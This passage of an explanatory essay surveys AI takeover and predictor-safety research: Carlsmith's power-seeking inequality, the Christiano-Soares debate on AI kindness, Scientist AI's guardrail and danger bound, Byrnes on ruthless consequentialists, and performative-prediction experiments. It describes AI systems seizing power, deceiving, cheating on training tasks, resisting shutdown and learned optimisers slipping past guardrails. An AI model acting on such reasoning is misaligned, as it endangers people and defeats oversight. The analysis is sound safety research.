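Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect an AI to want ever more energy. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count that as a failure and build another. An easygoing system might also find that the easiest way to get what it wants is to build a successor that isn't easygoing. And if training leaves a system with a hundred separate preferences, probably at least one of them is open-ended, so that a little more energy always helps satisfy it. The system would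 then still want the Sun's energy even if one power station could satisfy the other ninety-nine.

The argument about companies doesn't carry over to a network that nobody trains for anything except prediction. The argument about a hundred preferences could, if splintering happens, but Carlsmith has two objections to it. It assumes that an AI's motives will be numerous as well as strange, when it might instead care about a single odd correlate of its reward. And even if one preference does favour taking over the world, others may outweigh it. One can write his account of the decision as a rough inequality. An AI will try to seize power only if

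p × G > (1 − p) × L + I

where p is its chance of success, G is what it would gain over its best well-behaved option, L is what it would lose by failing, and I is how averse it is to the methods involved. If G is 1, L is 4 and I is 0, it will try only when its chance of success is above 80 per cent. If I is 1.5, it won't try even when success is certain.

When p is very close to 1, the possible loss hardly matters, and unless the system has some aversion to the methods, even a tiny gain is enough reason to act. Yudkowsky has such a system in mind, while Carlsmith is mostly thinking of earlier, weaker systems that have a lot to lose.

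### How little kindness would be enough

Sparing humans would take few resources, which is also a reason for hope, because a system that cared about people even slightly could easily do it. Yudkowsky himself notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, would keep everyone's body running.

In an online exchange with Nate Soares, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted that broad sympathy for other minds doesn't arise automatically. But he disputed that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms. People care a little about what weaker creatures want, he argued, even powerless ones. For example, they care slightly about cows getting what cows want, not only about having cows around. He suggested that if a trillionth of a superintelligence's preferences consisted of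 such concern, that might be enough to save us.

Soares paraphrased the reasoning roughly as follows. Humans are the only minds of this kind we have seen, and they turned out somewhat kind, so perhaps we should start with a chance of around 50 per cent that the next kind of mind will be too. Arguments that human kindness came from peculiar circumstances might lower that to 10 per cent, but not to 0.1 per cent. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky lists about ten such circumstances, including the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand other people, and might put the chance of kindness at 5 per cent for aliens and roughly zero for machine learning systems. Christiano found this unconvincing. He thought the list was a reason not to learn too much from the human case, but that an estimate close to zero requires already believing that kindness is a very strange thing for a mind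 to have.

Soares doubted that humans have the sort of kindness Christiano described. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if he could instead spend it on helping the fish become something greater and learn the meaning of friendship. His concern for fish depends on his other values, and an AI's concern for us might likewise depend on its other values. It might "help" people in a way they would find as bad as death. Christiano thought this approach to helping was peculiar to some utilitarians. Most people who want to help someone ask what that person wants, and they don't kill someone who wants to live. Another participant added that anyone unsure how to help an alien species can always leave it alone.

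A commenter raised a harder case for Christiano, in which someone wishes a creature well without caring whether its kind continues. The commenter hates factory farming and would spend a large part of their own resources to end it, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens.

Others doubted that a slight kindness would last. As a system thought its values through, it might stop favouring existing minds and come to prefer minds it found more impressive. One reply was that a system with any initial kindness would foresee a horrifying result of its reflection and avoid it. But the result might horrify only humans, not the system. Someone else asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness shouldn't also have a trillionth part of cruelty. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions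 at about 50 per cent, which he found almost as alarming as 95 per cent.

Sparing humans would probably require an AI to give up more than the sunlight that reaches Earth. Suppose it values energy in proportion to the amount it gets, and values human survival as much as a fraction w of the Sun's output. If sunlight were its only loss, it would spare us whenever w was above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the fraction that reaches Earth. But if sparing people also raised its chance of losing everything by one in a million, because somebody might sabotage it or build a competitor, the expected loss from that risk would be a millionth of the Sun's output, about 2,200 times the loss of sunlight. An AI that valued our survival at a billionth of the Sun's output would therefore spare us if it were already secure, but not if it faced that risk while still taking control.

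### Motives made from human text

A system trained on human writing may be more likely than an arbitrary alien to leave room for humans. Carlsmith thinks so because it learns concepts such as honesty early enough for motives to form around them, whereas our ancestors had no concept of reproductive fitness. He calls motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, so a machine that wanted paperclips, as we understand the word, would have human-like motives.

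He grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it. To support his view, he notes that researchers who look inside networks often find representations they recognise, though they are also more likely to notice and report the ones they recognise. He also complains that pessimists count strange behaviour as evidence for their view but don't count good behaviour against it. A reader replied that the pessimists' theory predicts good behaviour as long as the system can't escape control, so seeing it should hardly change their minds.

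Both can be right about different motives. An AI's good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence against a hidden plan, but better evidence against a mix of drives without a plan.

For a pure predictor, the human-text argument is weaker than it first looks, since predictive loss doesn't favour the kindness in the text over the spite. But the argument does weaken the comparison with aliens. If a network's drives drew on human concepts at all, a slight concern for people, or a slight taste for domination, would be less of a coincidence than in a mind that had never read about people.

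### Which preferences carry the danger

Omohundro's robot shows how much turns on the form of a preference, even when its subject stays the same.

| What the robot wants | Its reason to take control |
|---|---|
| As many good games as possible, for ever | Strong and permanent, since more energy means more games |
| 1,000 good games, and nothing afterwards | Little use for more energy, but some reason to prevent interruptions |
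| A good game within the next hour | Weak, because power takes time to gain and use |
| A good move in the position on the board | None, because later events can't improve the move |
| As many games as possible, and people alive | Strong, but it would spare people if that was cheap enough |

Limiting the quantity an AI wants helps less than one might expect. A robot that wants exactly 1,000 games could still use more resources to make sure it gets the last one, and could hand the job to a ruthless successor. A short horizon protects better, for the same reason that the tendency disappears from Turner and colleagues' example when γ is 0.

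Carlsmith puts most of his hope in preferences about the agent's own acts. Someone might refuse to lie now even if this will lead them to tell five lies later. Because they aren't trying to minimise lying in the world, their refusal gives them no reason to gather power. Such a preference may also keep an AI safe even if training gets it slightly wrong. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but departs from it in some unusual cases. The AI becomes dangerous only if those cases include situations where honesty was restraining it. In a talk in December 2025, Carlsmith observed that pessimists have an argument for the fragility of value but no comparable one for the fragility of corrigibility, a term he uses to mean roughly that a useful AI doesn't go rogue.

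The hope is weaker for a system that has both kinds of preference. An AI with a strong long-term aim and a rule against lying has a reason to look for a way to take over without lying, or to build a second AI without the rule. The aim will override the rule if the rule has too little weight, but giving the rule too much weight may make the AI too cautious about breaking it to be useful. Carlsmith thinks these problems may be solvable, especially while people can still limit what the systems can do. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain an AI that is smarter than people.

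## The case that a pure predictor has no stake in the world

A robot whose only goal is to find a good move in the current board position has no reason to take control of anything, and a machine that only predicts may have an even more limited goal. People proposed building purely predictive AI long before language models could hold a conversation. Their case began as a comparison with map software, and part of it is now a mathematical argument.

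### Tool AI

People repeatedly asked the charity evaluator GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. GiveWell's co-executive director, Karnofsky (2012), complained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent.

Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings and get another, and nothing in the program would lead it to trick the user into taking the first. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, as one can to any behaviour, but no such function drives the program.

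Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two short programs that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays the calculation, including the action's likely effects and the other options that scored well. He thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all existing software, and he expected the same of much more intelligent systems. Unlike an AI with its own goals that is locked in a box and questioned, a tool would have no goals and so no reason to deceive, although it might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first.

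Some people objected that a tool would have to act to gather the data it needed. Karnofsky answered that it could work from the data it had and recommend collecting more. Others expected advanced AI to come from a program that rewrites itself, which they thought would inevitably produce an agent. He replied that such a process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield another tool.

Yudkowsky answered later that year that the display step was harder than it sounded. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a search through billions of positions. A planner that proposed a DNA sequence to cure cancer might have no explanation that a human could check. Its developers would then want it to choose explanations that people understand, which would mean selecting outputs by their effect on the user. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks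 for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will certainly die soon, which leads him to kill himself and so gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally waits for human approval. Cars adjust their own stability control, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because the drawbacks of consulting a human would outweigh the benefits.

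His example is a good reply to any design that picks answers for their effects, but a weaker one to a machine that only gives probabilities. Given the evidence and some starting assumptions, the chance of rain tomorrow has one correct value, so the machine has nothing to choose. But Karnofsky also assumed that programmers wrote both steps themselves and could delete the one that acts. Nobody writes the steps inside a trained network, so a modern version of the argument has to show that training won't produce an agent inside the network.

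### Explaining people instead of imitating them

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has led the most detailed attempt to do this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain its observations and make predictions without pursuing goals. Scientists could use it in research, and it could check the actions of other AI systems or help design safer ones. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) added a partly formal argument that the predictor, Scientist AI's central component, would be safe.

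Bengio and colleagues start from a worry about ordinary language models that the pessimists share. A base model learns to write what people write, and people want to stay alive and sometimes lie to get their way. Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that a network trained to imitate people will also imitate their drives. According to the 2025 proposal, even ordinary human self-preservation could be dangerous in a system that can run many copies of itself and pass information between them at high speed.

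The remedy begins before training, when a program would mark every record in the training data as either a fact or a report of what somebody said. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the results of computations would count as facts. The Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is accelerating upwards, for example, but the program would record only that the society published this claim in 2025. Even a greeting such as "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, can be recorded as a true report that a particular person said it.

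The predictor must then judge the claim inside each report. If the data record that an author wrote X, training must include "X is true" as a possible part of the explanation. A component called the Explainer proposes other unobserved statements that might help explain the report, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to play a large part in the best explanations. If a chemical compound has some property, that fact can explain many reports of it in different languages and journals. They treat this as an assumption to test, along with the assumption that the predictor will understand factual questions on subjects where it has seen almost only people's claims.

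### A target that doesn't depend on the effects of an answer

Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a claim deserves once all the data have been taken into account:

P(claim given data) = P(claim) × P(data given claim) / P(data)

P(claim) is the prior, the probability before any data. In this design it covers every possible causal model of the world and could, for example, favour models with short descriptions. The training objective is zero only if all of the predictor's answers equal the posterior.

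To take an invented example, suppose the makers of tonics print "cures colds" on 95 per cent of their labels whether or not the tonic works, and the prior probability that a tonic works is 1 per cent. After reading "cures colds" on a label, the posterior is

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.01

The label is no evidence that the tonic works, so the predictor should still give a 1 per cent chance that it does. A base model continuing the label's text should give "cures colds" a probability of 95 per cent. Both numbers are accurate, because the base model is estimating what the label says, not whether the tonic works.

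Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it depends on the prior, the data and the form of the model, and not on the answer's effects. An honest answer can still be wrong, because with poor data or a bad prior the posterior may be badly mistaken.

### Training that ignores consequences

In consequence-invariant training, the real-world effects of a system's outputs never influence which system is selected. This rule covers the training objective, the procedure that updates the parameters, and the developers' choice among saved versions of the network. Developers would break the rule if they released several versions and kept the one whose forecasts turned out best, because that version might have done well by making its own forecasts come true.

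The predictor must still learn about consequences, because it has to predict what would happen if somebody released a particular forecast. But the events that follow a release can't affect the training run that produced the forecast, although a later run may include them as ordinary records.

Bengio and colleagues also express the rule mathematically, using symmetry. They consider ways of reshuffling possible futures that leave the past and the prior unchanged, and require training to treat a predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and the published forecast affects the chance of each move. To steer the marker to +5, a predictor would have to favour a step to the right at both −3 and +3. But left and right are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant predictor that favours right at −3 must favour left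 equally strongly at +3. It therefore can't steer the marker to +5 from every starting point.

It could still steer the marker to zero, because a pull towards zero from both sides stays the same when mirrored. The protection covers only goals that some reshuffling of the future would change, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how many dangerous real-world goals it covers. They apply the rule to the training process and not to every network produced along the way, because a half-trained network will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

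The rule removes any direct reward for changing the world, but unintended drives could still arise as by-products. Bengio and colleagues address this risk with an argument from probability.

### The guardrail and the bound

Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, controls what happens to each prediction. Before releasing one, it queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the prediction if the increase reaches a set threshold. For example, if releasing a prediction would raise the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the log-odds would rise by 0.69, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the prediction.

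A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than an agreed limit over the whole period of use. Because the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm, either very badly or through many separate errors that combine to make the harm more likely.

The central result limits the probability that training produces such a predictor:

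P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

All possible predictors are sorted into narrow bands by their loss, and each is weighted by how often it would turn up among networks with random starting parameters. R_shell is the largest dangerous share, by weight, in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within any band.

After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad times its initial share, which was at most R_shell. Each band's share is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all the bands.

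To illustrate with invented numbers, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training can multiply that share by at most a thousand, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the share by a billion, the bound is 1, which is useless because no probability is higher than 1.

### Whether the two factors are small

Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality but only argue that the factors are small. They say the theorem is just algebra once one accepts the condition on C_bad, and that nobody can directly calculate either factor in practice. The formal condition requires only that C_bad be finite, so a value of a billion would satisfy it.

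They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 of its messages to each user. If 1 per cent of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

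Mistakes inside a network often have a common cause. If one predictor in a million had a faulty internal rule that classed all emotional dependence as harmless, those predictors could make all 10,000 mistakes together, and the dangerous share would be about one in a million instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The kind of drive pessimists fear would be another common cause. Bengio and colleagues recognise the general problem in an appendix, noting that the share could be much larger if harmful errors lie in directions that hardly change the loss. Developers also can't find R_shell by simple sampling, because networks with random parameters almost never predict well, so the sample would contain practically none in the low-loss bands.

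The argument that R_shell is small resembles the counting arguments that Belrose and Pope criticised, except that its conclusion is reassuring. Their example of the network that learned to add shows that training can regularly produce a very rare outcome if it is biased towards that outcome. The safety argument therefore also depends on C_bad.

Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because nothing in consequence-invariant training points towards dangerous predictors. Any increase in their share would have to come from an accidental link between danger and something training responds to, such as accuracy, coherence or the size of the gradients. The appendix divides the problem into four terms:

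P(dangerous within a band) ≤ exp(K + K₀ + ln N − S)

S measures how rare a harmful pattern of errors would be in a neutral sample of the band. N is the number of such patterns, and K₀ allows for bias in the random starting parameters. K measures how much training can concentrate on dangerous predictors by accident. With the invented values S = 50, ln N = 10, K₀ = 5 and K = 15, the limit is e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion. If K were 40, the exponent would be +5, and the limit would be above 1 and rule nothing out. Bengio and colleagues expect S to grow with the enormous number of possible questions, while K depends on the details of the harm and does not grow with that number. They suggest testing this by checking whether gradients and similar measurements can identify which of several equally accurate predictors are dangerous.

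A learned optimiser, a network that searches for outputs that serve an internal goal, could make the bound useless. Predicting people very well might require planning machinery that usually comes with a lasting drive. If most networks that accurate have the drive, R_shell is large, and if only the ones that gradient descent reaches easily have it, C_bad is large. Either could be true even though the training objective never scored the consequences of a prediction.

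Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter, because a learned optimiser would still need a rare, coordinated pattern of errors to cause the harm. They add that its scheming should either show up in the Explainer's statements or raise the loss.

The rise in loss could be very small. Suppose questions about harm make up 1 per cent of the training weight, the optimiser answers one in a thousand of them wrongly, and each wrong answer adds 5 to the loss. The average loss then rises by only 0.00005. The optimiser would also need a way to recognise the few questions worth answering wrongly, and this extra mechanism makes training less likely to find such an optimiser. But researchers disagree about what gradient descent tends to build, and the theorem doesn't settle that.

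Experiments could show that the factors are too large. Researchers could train many predictors, compare those with similar losses, and search for dangerous ones. Finding several would refute a claim that R_shell is tiny, but, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, finding none wouldn't confirm it.

They offer a fallback to readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power the predictor should approach the posterior, so if the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the predictor is also safe in the limit. This argument doesn't depend on either factor, but it gives little assurance about a network that stops training before it reaches that limit. It also assumes that many individually acceptable answers won't add up to a disaster. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases added together, the total would be 10, and the odds of harm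 would be about 22,000 times as high.

### What this means for an ordinary base model

Much of the safety argument doesn't apply to a base model, because the two systems learn to answer different questions.

| | Base model | Scientist AI predictor |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns from a flat-Earth web page | How such a page continues | That a named source made the claim |
| What its probabilities are about | The next token | Whether a statement is true |
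| Influence of its outputs on training | None, if the text is fixed | None, by rule |
| Check for harm before release | None built in | The guardrail |

Like the Scientist AI predictor, a base model trained on a fixed collection of text gets no direct reward for changing the world. But when a base model continues a message from someone who is desperate not to die, it writes what a person with that drive would write, whereas the Scientist AI predictor would treat the message as evidence about its writer. For this reason Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model, although they think retraining one on their kind of data could be a useful experiment. They give requirements for the program that sorts facts from reports, but no finished algorithm.

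The predictor would still model how people talk. Bengio and colleagues argue that anyone could turn it back into an imitator by asking about the possible continuations of a text and recovering ordinary next-token probabilities from the answers.

They also leave several dangers outside their argument:

- People could deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm.
- Someone could build an agent on top of it, and the agent might be unsafe even if the predictor wasn't.
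- The network might hold beliefs that it can't put into words. The Explainer can only reveal what natural language can express, so Bengio and colleagues claim to have solved only part of the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.
- Honest mistakes could cause harm, because the data may not contain enough information to recognise a hazard.

They also set aside questions designed to trick the predictor, training data chosen to produce a harmful posterior, and groups of interacting predictors.

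### Byrnes on imitation and ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks imitation is why today's models behave fairly well. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, he told the interviewer Liron Shapira that he expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, but that his main concern is reinforcement learning and he works little on language models.

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that random actions would never accomplish something as difficult as building up a company over several years. He sees only two ways an AI could find the right actions in practice. It could want certain results and search for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism, or it could copy what a skilled human would do.

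He thinks a system that searches for results will be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it. If its objective is to make a person happy, it may consider drugging them by force. If its designers penalise lying, it may learn to avoid getting caught. An imitator isn't ruthless by default, because most of the people it copies aren't.

In a longer essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains why this kind of imitation is unlike anything people do. A person may take up skateboarding because they see a friend they admire doing it and want to be like the friend, or avoid it because they see someone they despise doing it. A base model needs no such motive, because training on text in which the next letter is "a" directly makes it more likely to output "a" in that context.

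Byrnes estimates that imitation accounts for about 99 per cent of the competence of current language models. He illustrates this with made-up figures for a difficult mathematical proof. The chance that the model gives a correct proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ with random parameters, 0.1 per cent after predictive training, and 1 per cent after training on human or AI feedback. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers might then raise it to 30 per cent. If we count each doubling of the chance as one bit, predictive training supplies 156 of the 164 bits, or 95 per cent. But the remaining 8 bits raise the chance from 0.1 per cent to 30 per cent, and training that supplies few bits could still have a large effect on a model's motives.

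Byrnes accepts that this last kind of training could have such an effect. In human writing, people who act kindly usually aren't planning a betrayal, so a model that copies them will mostly stay kind. Feedback from people removes much of the rude and incoherent behaviour, but the people giving it can't tell real kindness from a convincing act. Training for success on tasks favours whatever works, including deception, and Byrnes expects it to make faked kindness more common. He cites users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more, but also notes that faults in some early training tasks let models succeed by cheating.

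Byrnes's argument is reassuring about pure predictors, but he doesn't think they can become superintelligent. He imagines millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To match humanity's inventions, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks their errors would build up if they kept whatever seemed right. A selection process that worked would have to depend on results, and over the centuries it would replace the habits they had copied from people.

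A commenter objected that people's social instincts kept them from becoming ruthless as they invented writing and science, and that a good enough imitator might copy both those instincts and the way people invent things. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying advanced mathematics, but can't imitate the learning well enough to master an unfamiliar subject the same way. The commenter wondered whether people who forgot everything after an hour could still invent a great deal by keeping careful notes. If they could, a model that couldn't update its parameters might do the same.

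Scientist AI also challenges Byrnes's choice between imitation and consequentialism. It would keep ideas that explained the observations, so its ideas would be tested against reality, but it would get no reward for changing the world. Bengio and colleagues think this could drive scientific discovery, with people or the scaffold deciding which experiments to run. Byrnes could reply that choosing experiments and carrying a project through for years are the parts that require consequentialism. If he is right, the predictor might remain harmless while the people and programs around it did the dangerous part.

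### Following a predictor's plans

A short program can turn a pure predictor into an agent. The program lists a million possible plans and, for each plan, uses the predictor to estimate how likely a certain disease is to disappear within a year if someone carries it out. It then carries out the plan with the highest estimate. The program works because the predictions are accurate, and the predictor doesn't need any preference about the disease.

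Karnofsky's tool avoids this by having a person read the result before anyone acts. The protection is only as good as the person's understanding, and someone who approves every plan adds no protection. In Yudkowsky's DNA sequence example, even careful people might have to choose between trusting a plan they can't check and giving up the cure. Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway to gain power before their rivals. He answered that such developers would be ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore theories of safe AI too, so the proper response was security against them.

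Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be an agent even if its predictor isn't. They want any goals to be in the scaffold, where people can read and audit them, with the guardrail checking each action. Developers can change or delete a goal they can read more easily than one hidden among billions of parameters. But a readable goal can still lead to harm. If the goal is to cure a disease, a plan might be more likely to succeed if nobody could interrupt it, so the system could end up choosing plans that stop people from switching it off, as Omohundro warned.

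The guardrail would have to detect those plans, but it checks only for harms that people have specified. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that held up under strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

A larger search also makes a predictor's mistakes more dangerous, even if the predictor has no drives and the mistakes are uncoordinated. Suppose it wrongly clears only one in 10,000 harmful plans. If the search includes a million harmful plans, about 100 of them will pass the guardrail. The program will carry out one of these if its predicted chance of producing a cure is higher than that of every harmless plan.

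## When predictions change what they predict

People act on forecasts, so a forecast can alter the event it describes even if the predictor has no other way to affect the world. A predictor can therefore reduce its error either by learning more about the world or by producing outputs that push the world towards events that are easier to predict. A network training on archived text can only do the first, but many forecasting systems learn from events that happened after somebody read their forecasts.

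### The parable

In 2019 the alignment researcher Abram Demski published "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story about a company with a general-purpose forecasting machine. An intern worries that, because people act on the forecasts, several answers could each come true if the machine gave them, and it would have to choose between them. A mathematician points out that training doesn't select among these answers. It only adjusts the machine so that its output would have been closer to what happened, and the forecasts might keep changing and never settle on a self-fulfilling answer.

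In Demski's story, an economist compares the inside of the machine to a prediction market, where many small strategies gain influence by forecasting well. A strategy that could bring about an event the others hadn't expected would gain at their expense, so this competition might reward causing surprises rather than keeping things calm. Demski didn't endorse any one character's view, and he meant the ending partly to suggest that none of them had got it right.

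The intern's worry depends on training favouring a system because of its influence on the world. That can happen only if somebody reacts to the system's output, the reaction changes the error, and the error affects which system the developers end up with.

### A forecast with three right answers

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that published economic forecasts were bound to fail because they would change the activity they described. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), three later scholars replied that one can in principle find a forecast that equals the outcome it causes, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. For example, if a small change in a forecast probability never makes the actual probability jump, the two must be equal at some value from 0 to 1.

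Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for predictions that influence what they predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives as examples models that forecast share prices and the property company Zillow's price estimates, which affect what houses sell for. A forecast can also make itself false, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicted a jam there.

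Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. With slightly different numbers from theirs, suppose that after the newspaper prints a probability p, the actual probability of a run is

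f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.05) × (p − 0.5) × (p − 0.95)

The forecast equals the actual probability when p is 0.05, 0.5 or 0.95, because one of the brackets is then zero. Such values are called fixed points. The expected predictive loss at a fixed point is

−p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which comes to 0.20 at 0.05, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.20 again at 0.95. All three forecasts are accurate, but events that are nearly certain are easier to predict. If the newspaper tried out many forecasters and kept the one with the lowest loss after publication, it would tend to keep one that printed an extreme value. Its selection would be indifferent between a calm bank and a ruined one.

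A forecaster trained only on records of past bank runs gets no such signal, because what the newspaper later prints doesn't change which probabilities best fit those records.

The newspaper's editors couldn't tell from a record of accurate forecasts which kind of forecaster they had. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* points out that a streak of true predictions normally counts in a predictor's favour. A forecaster can also get such a streak by causing the bank runs it predicts.

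### Why honest scoring fails

Predictive loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. That holds if the forecast can't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules relies on this assumption, which McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

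Without the assumption, a forecaster can lower its loss by publishing an inaccurate forecast. If the newspaper prints 0.02 instead of 0.05, depositors are calmer and the actual probability of a run is 0.04. The forecast is half the actual probability, but the expected loss falls from 0.199 to 0.176 because a run is less likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions on how outcomes respond to forecasts, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the probabilities that result from making it. They also showed that the error is small when the forecast has little influence. For example, with two outcomes and a squared-error score, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most 5 percentage points if the actual probability moves by at most a tenth of any change in the forecast. In toy simulations, they often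 found errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent.

Changing the scoring rule helps only in simple cases. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules give accuracy exponentially more weight at some probabilities than at others, and a network trained with one might predict badly where the weight is low. They also proved that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, added audits to a two-outcome model and found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

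Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, regardless of how the predictions influence them, but that such predictions are often undesirable. The 0.95 forecast for the bank is an example, since it is perfectly accurate but ruins the depositors.

### Experiments with hidden incentives

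Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning systems would exploit this kind of influence when their designers didn't intend it. In the first test, a system repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Guessing zero for both minimizes the expected loss on the current round. But whenever its guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other number will be zero on the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but if the other number normally has a variance of 1, it also removes 1 from the expected squared error on the next round.

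Systems trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly alters settings such as the step size. With large populations, the systems often learned to make the bad guess. The loss formula was the same, but copies that had made their own next round easier were now more likely to be kept and duplicated.

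The second test used reinforcement learning in a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each system plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point on the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the system to count only its immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. The basic version behaved as intended, but population-based training again often produced systems that cooperated.

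A third result complicates the idea that only selection over longer periods is dangerous. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed the second test without any population. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Rewards are higher just after the system has cooperated. A system that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates at those times, so its estimate of the value of cooperating includes the benefit of the earlier move.

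Krueger and colleagues also tried to remedy this by repeatedly moving the systems between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each system's influence went to its successor. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its ordinary level in both tests, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent in one setting with a small population. The remedy didn't work in a simulated news service, where articles changed readers' interests and drove some readers away. There, population-based training improved predictions of readers' clicks sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more. The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60 per cent accurate.

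These experiments used tiny systems in environments built to make influence possible and easy to find, so they don't show how likely a language model is to discover such a strategy. But adding a selection step was enough to change the result, so the loss formula alone doesn't determine whether training rewards influence.

### Retraining on the consequences

Many companies retrain a model on fresh data after releasing it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which the model's predictions change its environment and developers train the next version on data from the changed environment. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats each round as two steps, in which developers optimise the model and its release then shifts the data distribution.

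This cycle can also make events harder to predict. Suppose a different bank's chance of a run is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the printed forecast. The only fixed point is 0.5. If a newspaper first prints 0.2, runs happen 26 per cent of the time. If it refits its model and prints 0.26, the rate rises to 30.8 per cent, and with further rounds the forecast approaches 0.5. The expected loss at that point is 0.69, the highest possible for an accurate forecast of two outcomes. A forecaster selected for low loss after publication would instead print about 0.04, even though the actual chance would then be about 13 per cent, because its expected loss would be 0.46.

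Refitting takes the latest data as given and only adjusts the forecast to match them. Oesterheld and colleagues think this could be a safer way to train, because the fixed point the model reaches then depends on accidents such as its starting forecast, not on which fixed point is easiest to predict.

Forecasts can still do harm by accident. With the first bank, a forecast that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.37, then 0.34, and eventually approaches 0.05. One that starts at 0.6 ends up near 0.95, and the bank will probably fail, although nothing in the training favoured that result. The same can happen with a single person who often asks a system what they will do next and then does what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the system learns the pattern, and its forecasts reinforce it.

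In the corresponding cycle for language models, people publish a model's output and a later model trains on it, so the earlier model influences its successor's data. Developers don't reward that influence as long as they only fit each new model to the text they have. Keeping whichever released version made the best forecasts would reward it, and consequence-invariant training forbids that.

### Whether a model of the past would take itself into account

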